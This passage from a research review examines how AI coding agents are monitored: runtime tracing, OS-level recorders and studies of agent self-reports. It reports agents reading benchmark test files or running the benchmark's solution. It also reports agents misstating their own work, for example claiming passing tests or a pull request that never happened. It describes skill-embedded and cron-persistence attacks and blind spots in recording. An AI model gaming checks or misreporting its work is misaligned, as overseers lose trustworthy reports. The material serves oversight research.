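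The theory also assumes that the record is reliable. *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (2026) proposes signals that track how an agent's behavior varies, but notes that software can compute only some of them if the harness doesn't expose intermediate steps and tool calls. Gaps in the record can also mislead, since a missing query proves a fault in the website agent only if the display shows every query that took place.

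Most of this theory assumes that people take in everything on the screen and draw the right conclusions. Under that assumption, an extra signal can never do harm, and 200 signals are at least as good as the three among them that matter. The model by Emmons and colleagues allows for mistakes, but only by assuming how often people make them. Theory can't predict how many signals a busy person will read, or whether someone who has never seen the code will understand what "blocked by Ground" means.

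## Technical measurements: what runtime records capture and miss

Developers can record the events for a display in the agent framework (the code library used to build the agent), at the harness's tool boundary (where the harness calls a tool and receives the reply), or in the operating system. Several studies from 2026 examine what these records contain but do not measure people's understanding, which is the subject of experiments with debuggers such as AgentStepper.

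### From an event to a signal on the screen

In the room booking, the first request for Birch timed out after 30 seconds. Many recorders would store that call as a span, a record of one operation with a start time, an end time and named fields. The OpenTelemetry project publishes conventions for naming the fields. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, the span could look like this, with shortened identifiers and an invented tool name:

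| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ID | run-7 | Identifies the run |
| Span ID | span-5 | Identifies this call |
| Parent span ID | span-1 | Points to the span for the whole run |
| Start and end | 10:02:11 to 10:02:41 | Gives the duration |
| gen_ai.operation.name | execute_tool | Marks the operation as a tool call |
| gen_ai.tool.name | book_room | Names the tool |
| gen_ai.tool.call.id | call_2 | Matches the call to the model's request for it |
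| error.type | timeout | Gives the kind of error |
| gen_ai.tool.call.arguments | Birch, Thursday, 14:00 | Shows what the agent asked for (off by default) |

The timeout reaches the screen in four steps:

1. The harness calls the booking tool through recording code, which opens a span. After 30 seconds the harness abandons the call, and the recording code fills in the error field and closes the span.
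2. The trace ID and the parent span ID link the span to the rest of the run. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, advises developers to pass a failed tool call's error status on to the parent span, so the failure is also visible one level up.
3. A filter reduces the volume. Busy services often keep only a sample of their runs, and software that picks the sample when a call starts can't favor the calls that will later time out.
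4. A viewer draws the spans as a tree or a timeline and marks the errors. Honeycomb's timeline relies on standard span names to recognize each type of operation.

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* describes a tree in which model calls and tool calls are siblings under the agent's span. A tool call's parent span ID therefore shows which run it belongs to, but not which model response led to it. The call ID would identify that response, because the model's message contains the same ID, but recorders leave messages out by default. Without them, the display has to match tool calls to responses by the order of the spans.

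A retry is harder to show than a timeout because the conventions list no retry field for tool calls. The second request for Birch appears as another span. Software can recognize it as a retry by finding an earlier failed call with the same tool and arguments. But recorders leave out arguments by default because they may contain sensitive information. Without them, the person would see three calls to the booking tool and couldn't tell that the first two were for Birch and the third for Elm.

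The runtime record will show that the constraint was broken only if somebody has written a check for it. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) describes a standard event that can carry the result of such a check, but OpenTelemetry doesn't perform the check. Even the refusal of the second request might not appear as an error. If the booking tool returns "room not free" as an ordinary reply, the call ends normally and the error field stays empty.

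### What agent frameworks record

Common coding agents already export some of these records. According to OpenTelemetry, Copilot in VS Code exports traces, metrics and events. Codex and Claude Code export log events and metrics, and Claude Code also exports traces in beta. *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) reports that Anthropic added trace export to its developer platform in October, also in beta.

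The conventions are still unfinished. OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice on the old page, directs readers to a separate repository for generative AI. Wang dates the move to June and lists the conventions as still in development, with no official release as of August 21. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* recommends that existing recorders keep their older version unless the user opts in to the newer one. Records from two agents can therefore use different fields for the same event, and a display built for one version may not show signals recorded in the other.

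A framework's record also covers only the operations that someone has written code to record. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that writing this code takes substantial engineering time for each new framework. The project is now testing agents that draft the code for engineers to review. Applications often run tools directly, outside the framework, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for those calls by hand. If they forget, the trace looks as though the call never happened.

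### What the tool boundary and the operating system add

A recorder at the harness's tool boundary avoids that gap because every call the harness runs passes through that boundary. The four-line log of the room booking is one such record. But the smallest unit in this kind of record is a single call, and one call can start a script that performs many actions.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker adds a line to a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent can consult. The line tells the agent to run a script before it reports its results. The harness records one command with exit code 0, which means success. The operating system's record shows that the script opened the user's private key and then connected to an unknown server.

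The operating system can provide this detail because programs must go through it to start other programs, open files or connect to a network. A recorder can log these requests, called system calls, for the agent and everything the agent starts, even if the agent, the framework and the script log nothing themselves. These recorders are also becoming easier to install. In October, OpenTelemetry (2026) released version 1.0 of a tool that records running Linux programs without changes to their source code. It uses eBPF, a mechanism for running small programs inside the core of the operating system.

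System calls reveal little about purpose, though, and cover only the computer on which they are recorded. For the room booking, they would show a connection to the booking server and no reply. Like the other two kinds of record, they would miss the reservation for Birch, which appeared only in the calendar.

### AgentSpy: comparing the record with a passing result

AgentSpy runs an agent inside a virtual machine and logs the system calls and network traffic of the agent and all the programs it starts. Fixed rules then condense the log into an execution summary, without using the agent or any other model. The summary lists commands, files and hosts (the other computers the agent contacted), with a count for each. In one task, the agent had to find invented references in a bibliography, and it ran code that looked up seven titles in Crossref, a database of publications. The harness recorded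 this code as a single action, but AgentSpy counted 35 connections.

Bühler and colleagues ran 77 tasks three times with each of three models, using Codex as the harness. They first checked whether the summaries reflect what an agent did. In 92.2% of comparisons, three runs of the same task resembled one another more than a set that included runs of another task. The test was fairly easy because the other task was always the one whose skills had the least similar documentation.

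Two of the authors then read the summaries for the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs had passed the task's tests, and found behavior that the test results did not show. In 16 of the 88, at least one run included activity they judged unrelated to the task. In six of these 16, the agent had read the benchmark's test files. In 15 of the 88, at least one run had reached the result without the guidance in the skills, and in two of those 15 the agent had run the benchmark's own solution.

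Some of the labels are debatable. In the bibliography task, the readers counted a DuckDuckGo search as unrelated activity because the task hadn't asked for it. But the agent searched the web after Crossref returned only loose matches, so the search did serve the task. The list of hosts can't show that connection. Whenever an agent's intent was unclear, the readers went back to the harness's record of its reasoning and actions, but a person with only the summary might have drawn the wrong conclusion.

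A separate test used five attacks hidden in scripts that came with skills. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of 25 runs, and AgentSpy's rules caught 14 of those 18. The rules raised no false alarms in the other 32 runs, including 25 without the malicious instruction. All four misses involved the same attack, which changed a setting so that the agent's code might later go to an attacker's server. The change stayed within the folder where the agent was allowed to work, and no rule covered it.

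To measure the overhead of recording, Bühler and colleagues ran each of 12 tasks ten times with it and ten times without. They found no significant slowdown, but the agent's running time varied so much that they could have detected only a large one. In eight of the 12 comparisons, the typical run was faster with recording, which must be due to chance.

### A job that runs after the agent has finished

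AgentSpy stops recording when the agent finishes, so it misses anything the agent has scheduled to run later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which an agent is tricked into writing a script and adding it to cron, the Linux program that starts jobs at set times. The agent then exits. An hour later, cron runs the script, which opens a connection that lets the attacker run commands on the computer.

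| Place of the recorder | While the agent runs | An hour later |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The request and the tool call that schedules the job | Nothing |
| Harness's tool boundary | The command and its exit code | Nothing |
| Operating system, only the agent and programs it starts | The script and the schedule entry as the agent writes them | Nothing |
| Operating system, all programs | The same | The job and its connection, linked at best to the agent's session |
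| AgentLoupe | The same, labeled with the model interaction | The job and its connection, with the same label |

The same gap affects harmless requests. If a user asks for a weekly cleanup and the job deletes the wrong folder the following Monday, the framework's trace ends several days earlier, with a successful tool call. Someone investigating the missing folder has no reason to open that trace.

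To close this gap, AgentLoupe reads the agent's traffic with the model just before encryption and just after decryption, and gives each new prompt an ID. When the agent's process starts another program, writes a file or opens a connection, AgentLoupe attaches the ID to that program, file or connection. A program that later opens or runs a labeled file gets the same ID. In the cron case, the script kept the ID of the interaction that produced it, so AgentLoupe could trace the connection an hour later to that interaction.

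Labels can spread until almost everything on the computer has one. AgentLoupe limits this spread by starting a new ID with each independent prompt and storing a reference to the old one. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often AgentLoupe creates false links or misses real ones. Their evidence consists of the cron case and a second case in which one session left a malicious instruction in a file and a later session followed it.

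They also state that AgentSight, an earlier recorder, can't trace either case because it follows only the agent's own processes and matches events that occur close together. They infer this from AgentSight's design and leave a direct comparison on such cases to future work.

On average over five runs, AgentLoupe increased the time an agent needed by 4.5% for studying a code repository, 8.0% for writing a program and 7.7% for compiling one. AgentSight added 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7% on the same tasks. With its labels switched off, AgentLoupe was 0.1% faster on the compiling task than no recorder at all, so these small differences are probably partly noise.

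### Programs that an agent writes

An operating system's record covers what a program does to files and networks but not the program's internal logic. In the Blender task, none of these recorders could have shown which object blocked the trees unless the agent's script had logged it.

In *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (July 2026), Tao, Zhang and colleagues tested whether coding agents write useful logging. They collected 1,223 functions, 441 from 10 open-source systems and 782 from 8 industrial ones, and removed the statements that produce logs, traces and metrics. Agents based on three models then had to restore those statements, given the rest of the code. Two scores, each from 0 to 1, measured whether the new statements were in the right places and whether they mentioned the same things as the originals.

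When the prompt didn't mention logging, GPT-5.5 scored 0.551 for placement and 0.357 for content. When asked for better logging, it wrote more log statements, but they were no more accurate, and the scores fell to 0.505 and 0.260. Examples from the same file helped all three models, but their content scores stayed below 0.4. The content score compares each statement's words with those of the human original, so a useful statement in different words loses points, and the originals weren't necessarily ideal.

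In a second test, which made no comparison with human logging, the agents built complete systems from 200 specifications, and the researchers injected 13 kinds of faults, such as a crashed database or a wrong clock. They counted a fault as visible only if the logs contained explicit evidence of it.

| Model | Placement score (with examples) | Content score (with examples) | Visible faults, all systems | Visible faults, systems that ran | Visible faults with logging guidance, all systems |
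|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.594 | 0.383 | 4.95% | 6.56% | 13.62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.633 | 0.398 | 6.32% | 8.28% | 7.31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.448 | 0.367 | 13.99% | 20.62% | 16.53% |

About a quarter to a third of the systems, depending on the model, never ran. The figures for all systems include these, so the figures for running systems are a better measure of the logging, but they are still low. Tao and colleagues drew the guidance from about 200 code changes that engineers had made after real failures, and it clearly helped only GPT-5.5.

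The model rankings differ between the two tests, although Tao and colleagues treat the results as consistent. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the worst at restoring human logging but the best at making faults visible. With three models this could be chance, but it suggests that resemblance to human logging is a poor measure of usefulness. The second test also had no human-written systems for comparison. Some faults, such as a busy processor, may cause so little trouble that ordinary human logging would miss them too. Newer models may do better than these three.

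The second test measured detection, which is an easier oversight task than diagnosis. A fault counted as visible if it produced a log line such as "database timeout", even if the line didn't show why the database was slow. A person could probably diagnose an even smaller share of the faults from these logs.

### What stays out of the record

Developers often choose which events to record by how many records they produce, though in theory the aim is to find the smallest sufficient set. AgentSpy leaves out very frequent system calls, including those that read the clock. Agent-written systems revealed a wrong clock less often than any other fault, in 1.26% of cases. If an agent books the wrong day because its computer's date is wrong, both the program's own log and the system calls may look normal.

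Records can also repeat a tool's mistake. If the booking tool returns a confirmation for Elm but never saves the reservation, the harness logs a success. None of these studies measured how often tools report success when nothing has changed. Tao and colleagues come closest. They describe a system that kept logging the standard web code for "created" while its clock was wrong.

System call logs only partly help detect such false successes, even when the change should have happened on the same computer. AgentSpy logs that a program opened a file for writing, but not whether the contents changed. Checking the state after each important action and recording the result separately is more reliable. For the room, this means sending the booking system a second request to check who holds Elm. If this check had covered all the agent's bookings, it would also have found the forgotten reservation for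 Birch.

More detailed recording gives people more to read. In the cron case, only five interactions with the model produced 165 raw log entries, which Bao and colleagues passed to another language model for analysis. A person who had to read them all would be doing source inspection.

Detailed records also contain private data. Because AgentLoupe reads traffic in unencrypted form, its records can include anything the user typed and any file the agent sent to the model. By default, OpenTelemetry records no instructions, inputs or outputs. For live services with sensitive data or high volume, it recommends storing this content elsewhere, which allows separate access controls. The person overseeing the room booking may not have access to this content, and would then see that a booking call timed out but not that it was for Birch.

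## Real sessions: how much of the log a summary carries

Users may never learn of an event that a recorder has captured. People who delegate work to a coding agent usually read its closing message first, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of the log that message covers. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on their own projects. The sessions contain 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of them come from Claude Code.

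### Three records of one session

A session can leave three records: the agent's stated plan, the log of its tool calls, and its self-report, which in this study is the session's last message. To compare them, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich first used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to split the plans and reports into separate steps and claims. They then sorted the steps in each record into six types, such as reading, writing and executing commands.

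Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a calendar program. The agent plans to read the date code, change it and run the tests. The log of this invented session has six steps:

| Step | Action | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the date code | Read |
| 2 | Run the tests: timeout | Execute |
| 3 | Run the tests again: one fails | Execute |
| 4 | Read the time-zone settings | Read |
| 5 | Change the date code | Write |
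| 6 | Read the changed code | Read |

The agent then reports, "I changed the date code and ran the tests." Both claims are true, but the agent ran the tests before the change and did not run them again.

In the formulas below, P is the plan (read, write, execute), L is the log and R is the report (write, execute). n is the number of steps in a record, and LCS is the length of the longest sequence of steps that two records share in the same order, with gaps allowed.

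| Measure | Formula | Invented session |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 1 − LCS(P, L) / n(P) | 1 − 2/3 = 0.33 |
| Omission | 1 − (logged steps that a claim refers to) / n(L) | 1 − 2/6 = 0.67 |
| Recoverability | 2 × (correctly inferred steps) / (inferred steps + n(L)) | 2 × 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.5 |
| Repair | LCS(R, P) / n(R) − LCS(R, L) / n(R) | 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5 |

Divergence is 0 when the agent carries out every planned step in order. For recoverability, a model given only the report lists the types of action the report implies, and the formula (an F1 score) compares that list with the log, ignoring order. Repair is positive when the report resembles the plan more than it resembles the log. Here the report puts the change before the tests, as planned, although the agent did them in the reverse order.

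### One action in eleven

On average, the self-reports referred to 9.4% of the logged actions. The recoverability score had a median of 0.143 and a mean of 0.202, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as recovery of about a fifth of the log.

Both results depend heavily on the lengths of the session and the report. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Each claim could match only one action, even a claim like "I updated all twelve test files", so a report with four claims could cover at most 7% of 59 actions. The recoverability score has a similar ceiling. A model that infers four actions from such a report scores at most 0.13, even if all four are right. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich rejected a score of this form as their main measure of repair because of that ceiling, but used one for recoverability.

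They also compared the log of the whole session with its last message alone, although the collection contains about seven agent messages per session and earlier messages may have covered earlier work. Leaving out earlier messages can make a large difference. In the coding runs that Xu and colleagues studied, a model answered 23.9% of questions correctly from the latest report, less than half its score from all the reports together. The one-in-eleven figure therefore describes what a developer learns on returning at the end of a session, and probably understates what someone who followed the conversation would know.

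A report that omits a lot is a weak sign that the developer will later change or remove the agent's code. Omission was 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where that happened.

### Reports that follow the plan

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could calculate repair for the 2,327 sessions that had all three records. The median was zero, so reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log. When agents followed their plans exactly, the typical report was closer to the log. The further execution departed from the plan, the more the report tended to resemble the plan relative to the log, with a rank correlation of 0.55 between divergence and repair. Adjusting for the lengths of the three records barely changed the relationship.

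How common this tendency is depends on how repair is defined. Repair was positive in 38.7% of sessions under the main definition and in 73.1% under the alternative.

Part of the relationship could also come from how the researchers classified steps. They classified steps in plans and reports by their wording, but steps in the log by tool and command. Suppose an agent plans to "check" a file, checks it with a command that the rules count as execution, and reports that it "checked" the file. The plan and the report would then match each other but not the log, which would raise both divergence and repair even though the report is accurate. The adjustment for length doesn't rule this out.

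If summaries do lean toward the agent's plan, that matters for diagnosis. An agent may depart from its plan because something went wrong, and a summary that follows the plan would hide the departure.

### Failures are what gets lost

A good summary leaves out most steps, so a high omission rate isn't a fault in itself. In *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), two researchers reviewed 96 runs of web agents and marked each step that someone would need to trace or verify the answer. They marked 297 of 1,177 steps, or 25%. If coding sessions are similar, a report could omit about three quarters of the steps and still let a reader check the result.

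But those researchers excluded failed attempts and retries that brought no new information. A reader looking for a fault needs different steps from one checking an answer. In the room booking, the first request for Birch looked like a failed attempt, so the researchers might have dropped the one step that explains the double booking.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measure doesn't distinguish failed steps from other steps. Xu and colleagues sorted their questions by topic and compared a model that read only the reports with the agent, which still had its full context. The model did worse on every topic, with the largest gap, 82 percentage points, on failures. The gap was 64 points for options the agent had rejected, 62 for the state of the environment, and between 26 and 39 for the other topics. Since the agent can't have scored above 100%, the reports supported at most 18% of the answers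 about failures.

The gap for risks was only 29 points, possibly because the researchers ended every session by asking the agent to assess the remaining risks, which ordinary users may not do. Xu and colleagues didn't count retries or workarounds separately, so the evidence on those is less direct.

One of their examples shows how an agent's reports can omit a failure. An agent temporarily undid its own changes to see how the tests behaved without them. The command crashed after reverting the files but before running any tests. The agent restored its work from backups, tried again, and later reported only the final test results. This caused no harm, but if the agent had restored the wrong version, a developer who read the reports would have had no reason to suspect this step.

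Reports often mention an event without enough detail to be useful. Two people reviewed 195 facts that the model had failed to recover from the reports. After weighting, one estimated that the reports had mentioned 55% of the missing information, but too vaguely to answer the question, and the other estimated 59%. In a follow-up test on such cases, adding another brief mention made no difference, while adding evidence from the log raised scores by 19 points. The researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence, so an ordinary summary would probably raise scores less.

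### How often the claims are wrong

A report can also include false claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure this by checking each claim against the log. Fixed rules settled 45% of the claims, and a language model judged most of the rest. To test the model, they hand-coded 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts. The model had accepted 66 of these claims, and the human coder accepted 36. The model accepted 37 claims that the coder rejected and rejected seven that the coder accepted.

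The rejected claims included "All tests pass" from a session in which the agent had only searched the test files. Another agent claimed to have created a pull request (a proposed code change) when it had only inspected an existing test run.

The model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims is therefore unreliable, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion from it. The human coder's results don't give a general rate of false claims either, because the researchers sampled only claims that the rules couldn't settle and chose them to cover the model's different verdicts.

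Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from SWE-chat, for episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The model found 16,118 such episodes, and human reviewers confirmed 93% of a sample of 200. The agent reported its own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes, typically by claiming success too early.

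That percentage is a share of complaints, so it excludes false reports that nobody noticed and errors that developers fixed without comment. In 28% of the inaccurate reports, the agent had also broken an explicit requirement, often while reporting it as met. A runtime signal for broken constraints could have exposed some of these cases. In about 48% of cases, the researchers' model labeled the cause of the inaccuracy as undeterminable from the conversation.

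Inaccurate reporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026, while the number of complaints per user message fell. Tang and colleagues found that the share rose in both command-line and code-editor sessions, but neither rise was statistically significant by itself. Inaccurate reporting occurred in 27% of command-line episodes and 20% of code-editor episodes, and command-line sessions became more common over the period, which may explain part of the overall increase.

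In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) come closer to a true error rate because they checked reports whether or not anyone had complained. One researcher compared 435 randomly sampled SWE-chat reports with the preceding record, and another verified the labels. In 37.24% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the record or went beyond what it supported. Such a claim may still be true, so the share of reports with a false claim could be lower.

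Yang and colleagues also analyzed 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user's challenge, to see what kinds of errors agents make. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent that had to fix errors about missing database tables added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist, but the code discarded every instruction it was supposed to run. The agent found the cause only after the user restarted the server and got the same errors.

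In that case a complaint about the visible result was enough, unlike in the Blender task. Sorting out such a claim still takes time. The median case took three further messages from the user and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity, and the averages were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes. These times exclude the user's pauses to read and think.

### Checking a report automatically

Models may still be able to judge such claims, even though Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's check failed. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses the much newer GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record and cite evidence for its verdict. Its instructions draw on the error types the researchers had found in the withdrawn claims.

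| Method | Share of unfaithful claims found | Share of alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra with a simple request | 59.7% | 78.8% |
| FaithDetector | 87.0% | 90.9% |

The published scores imply that about 480 of the 2,356 test claims, or one in five, were unfaithful. The same team defined the error types and labeled the test claims, so FaithDetector may agree less well with other people's judgments. In one false alarm, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards. The annotators accepted the claim because that command normally creates the file.

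FaithDetector flags claims that the reader shouldn't trust. Its warnings may keep a developer from accepting unfinished work, but they don't necessarily show why the work failed. FaithDetector also can't flag a failure that the report leaves out.

### Summaries by another model or by fixed rules

A second model can write the summary from the log to reduce omissions, but it can't recover events that the log doesn't contain. Xu and colleagues had a model with access to the full context rewrite the agents' reports at about the same total length. The share of questions a reader model could answer rose from 67.2% to 75.5%.

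In another experiment, they kept the original reports and added different kinds of summary. They then asked about facts that the reports had omitted and that a reader couldn't infer:

| Text added to the reports | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7% |
| Ordinary summary | 3.1% |
| Targeted summary, similar length | 11.0% |
| Summary with a fixed structure | 28.1% |
| Targeted summary, no matched length | 60.2% |

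The targeted summaries prioritized failures, facts, progress and the state of the environment. The longer version was more than three times the length of the ordinary summary, so much of its advantage may come from length. The model that wrote the ordinary summaries had access to the log, but in the main set of runs, an ordinary summary reduced the gap on failures only from 82 to 81 points. Access to the log clearly isn't enough, so a designer who wants failures in the summary has to ask the model to include them.

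Fixed rules can guarantee that a summary includes certain events. For example, AgentSpy's rules list every host an agent contacted, but they can't explain why. *TraceSIR* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines rules with models. A program first arranges the log in a table of the agent's thoughts, actions and results. One model-based agent then shortens long entries, another looks for errors and their root causes, and a third combines the findings from many runs into a report.

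The researchers tested TraceSIR on 150 failed runs from web research, tool use in simulated customer service, and coding. Six specialists rated its reports without knowing which system had produced them. Using Claude 4.6, TraceSIR scored 81, 77 and 89 out of 100 in the three areas, against 66, 74 and 77 for Claude Code with the same model. Its explanations of root causes scored higher in two areas and tied in the third.

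These ratings measure how insightful and well supported the explanations seemed. The researchers had no list of known causes to check them against, so a convincing but wrong diagnosis could have scored well. A model that rated the same reports sometimes gave much higher scores than the specialists did. The specialists gave 53 to a TraceSIR report on tool use, written with the weaker model GLM-5, and the model gave it 89.3.

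### Claims tied to log entries

A summary can also link each claim to the part of the record that supports it. In the invented session, a link from "ran the tests" to step 3 would show the reader that a test had failed and that the agent hadn't changed the code yet.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) builds such links after the session. Fixed rules turn the session into an ordered set of records. A model then groups the records into steps and phases and draws labeled connections between them, such as "produces", "checked by" and "supports". The reader can start from a claim in the final answer, follow the connections to a file or test, and open the original record.

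In one of two case studies, an agent analyzed air-quality data. Its first script failed because a software component was missing, and LEDGER connected the error to the repair and the successful second run. In the other, an agent added a function to a code library and tested it, then noticed an unhandled case, fixed it, and added another test. The agent's final message reported one passing test run, whereas the graph showed which test covered which behavior. Kim and colleagues didn't measure how often the connections are right, and they warn that the model can group records wrongly or miss a connection.

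The agent can also supply the links as it writes. *TRACER* (2026) attaches to every sentence a record of the tool call behind it, the specific evidence and how that evidence supports the sentence. Training with these records made the agents' answers more accurate and easier to trace. For scientific agents, *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) proposes a common format that stores every claim with its evidence and a record of how the claim was verified.

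HANSEL reports accuracy for a related task, in which a model picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer and highlights the relevant passages. The model found 86.3% of the pages that human annotators had marked, and 80.2% of the pages it selected were correct. Of 532 highlighted passages, 83.8% were visible on the page and relevant to the answer. In some of the other cases, the model had treated its own reasoning as text on the page. HANSEL also instructs the model to discard abandoned plans and blocked pages, so it is better suited to checking an answer than to finding out why a run went wrong.

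Even a correct link doesn't prove a claim about an outcome, and 32% of the claims in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's study were about outcomes. In the database case, "This ensures tables exist" could have linked to a real change in the code while the tables were still missing. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest linking each outcome claim to the action that verified it, and marking the claim if the log contains no such action. From a mark on the database claim, the user would have learned that the agent had never checked for the tables, but not that its code was discarding the instructions to create them.

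## Experiments with developers who look for the fault in a failed run

A summary or a link to a log entry helps only if the reader can use it to work out what went wrong. Several research teams have tested this by giving people the record of a failed run, either in a new display or as ordinary logs, and asking them to find the fault. Most participants were software developers, AI researchers or computer science students, who could in principle have debugged the run themselves.

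### When the researchers knew the fault

AgentStepper, a debugger for coding agents, shows a run as two parallel conversations, one between the harness and the language model and one between the harness and its tools. A model summarizes each message in one sentence. A side panel lists the code changes after every tool call, and the reader can open any message or change in full.

Hutter and Pradel (2026) tested AgentStepper with six computer science students and six doctoral candidates. Half of them used AgentStepper, and the other half read the log files and console output in a code editor. Each person had 12 minutes to find a bug in the harness of RepairAgent, which fixes faulty programs, and another 12 to find one in the harness of ExecutionAgent, which installs a software project and runs its tests. The researchers left one AgentStepper user out of both tasks because this person already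 knew the two agents. In each task, three of the remaining five AgentStepper users found the bug, compared with one of the six log readers.

In another task, the same people had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which SWE-agent, a coding agent, had to add income tracking to a personal finance program and got stuck repeating the same edit. Here the display made almost no difference, with median scores of 67% for AgentStepper and 64% for the logs. Some questions were about details that people could probably find by searching the text of the log, such as which packages the agent had installed. In both groups, people who knew more about agents generally scored higher.

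VibeTrace draws a run as a graph in which each node is one action and failed actions are red. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) wrote a multiple-choice question about each of ten excerpts from real coding sessions. Twenty people with experience of coding agents saw five excerpts as VibeTrace graphs and five as the plain terminal output of OpenCode, the agent VibeTrace is built on. They answered 95% of the questions correctly with the graphs and 76% with the terminal output. They took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with the graphs and 99.7 seconds with the terminal output.

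These questions were easier than the bugs in the AgentStepper experiment. The researchers had already cut out the relevant part of each session, and the right answer was among the options. That probably explains why people did well with plain terminal output. Some questions were about the root cause and others only about what the agent had done or where an error had occurred, and the averages combine all of them. VibeTrace clearly helped people read an excerpt faster, but the experiment is weaker evidence of whether they could diagnose a long run.

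*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested a display that includes the diagnosis. A model sorts the failure into a category and writes a report with a flow diagram, an explanation of the root cause and recommended fixes. Ten developers and ten people from product management, design and data annotation each looked at three failures. They had the raw trace for one, the trace plus an explanation from a chatbot of their choice for another, and the report for the third.

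| Group and measure | Raw trace | Trace and chatbot | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, root cause correct | 42% | 68% | 89% |
| Developers, time to understand | 8.4 minutes | 5.2 minutes | 3.0 minutes |
| Others, root cause correct | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Others, time to understand | 12.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

People who don't program for a living named the root cause more accurately with the report than developers did with the raw trace. This result matters because no other experiment here had a separate group of non-technical participants, but it needs caution. The report stated the root cause, so participants only had to understand and repeat it. The model had put 6 of the 32 failures in the wrong category, and Joshi doesn't say how people did when the report was wrong. The paper also contradicts itself in places. For example, it attributes 43.8% of the failures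 to planning, but its own list contains only one planning failure out of 32.

### When there was no answer key

The experiment in *DiLLS* used complete runs of Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which one agent plans the work and four others search the web, read files, write code and run it. The researchers chose four runs, and the system gave a wrong answer in each. In one, it had to find a 2001 article and work out how many more questions in the article's first table were about dogs than about owners.

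DiLLS presents such a run in three layers. The top layer lists each plan, the actions in it, and whether each action was completed, failed or never started. The middle layer summarizes the operations within an action, and the bottom layer contains the log entries. DiLLS fills the upper layers by asking the agents about their plans and progress during the run, so part of the display is self-reported. For comparison, the researchers replaced the layers with a chronological log.

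Twelve developers each spent 20 minutes examining one run with DiLLS and 20 minutes examining a different run with the log. They reported an average of 3.67 failures with DiLLS and 2.25 with the log. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 4.50 with DiLLS and 3.42 with the log.

Nobody had a list of the true failures, so these counts don't measure accuracy. The researchers asked participants to show evidence for each failure, which should have ruled out pure guesses. But a longer list may contain several symptoms of the same cause, or errors from which the agents later recovered. The counts also don't distinguish the failure that produced the wrong answer from the rest, though a developer who found only that one would have a better diagnosis than one who found four others.

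The participants agreed with one another more often when they used DiLLS. Three people examined each run in each condition, and all three reported the same failure in 58% of cases with DiLLS and in 20% with the log. This agreement is weaker evidence than usual that the diagnoses were right, because DiLLS marks certain actions as failed, and three people who read the same mark are likely to report the same failure. A wrong mark could therefore lead all three to the same wrong diagnosis.

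In *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) also used failed runs of Magentic-One. Their tool, AGDebugger, shows the agents' messages and lets a developer return to an earlier message, edit it and restart the run from there. An overview shows how the resulting versions of the run differ. Six people at Microsoft each examined one run with AGDebugger and one with a reduced tool that showed the messages but had no restart function or overview. They had 15 minutes per run.

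Participants described the errors equally well in both conditions. They spent about ten of the 15 minutes reading before they edited anything, and the logs of the two runs were only about 6,400 and 7,200 words long. Five of the six still preferred the full version. Both versions displayed the messages in the same way, so the experiment mainly tested whether restarting helps with diagnosis. Restarting made no visible difference in the 15 minutes.

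Two further studies collected only participants' opinions. One of them, *XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025), tested XAgen, a tool that turns the log into a flowchart of agents, tasks and tools and uses a language model to judge whether each task's output meets its goal. Eight people were asked to improve two workflows that the researchers had set up badly. One produced a web page without its style rules, and the other a poor literature review. Participants rated XAgen above a combination of raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring dashboard, on all four questions about their experience. In later work, the researchers plan to measure how long people take to find errors and how accurately they correct them.

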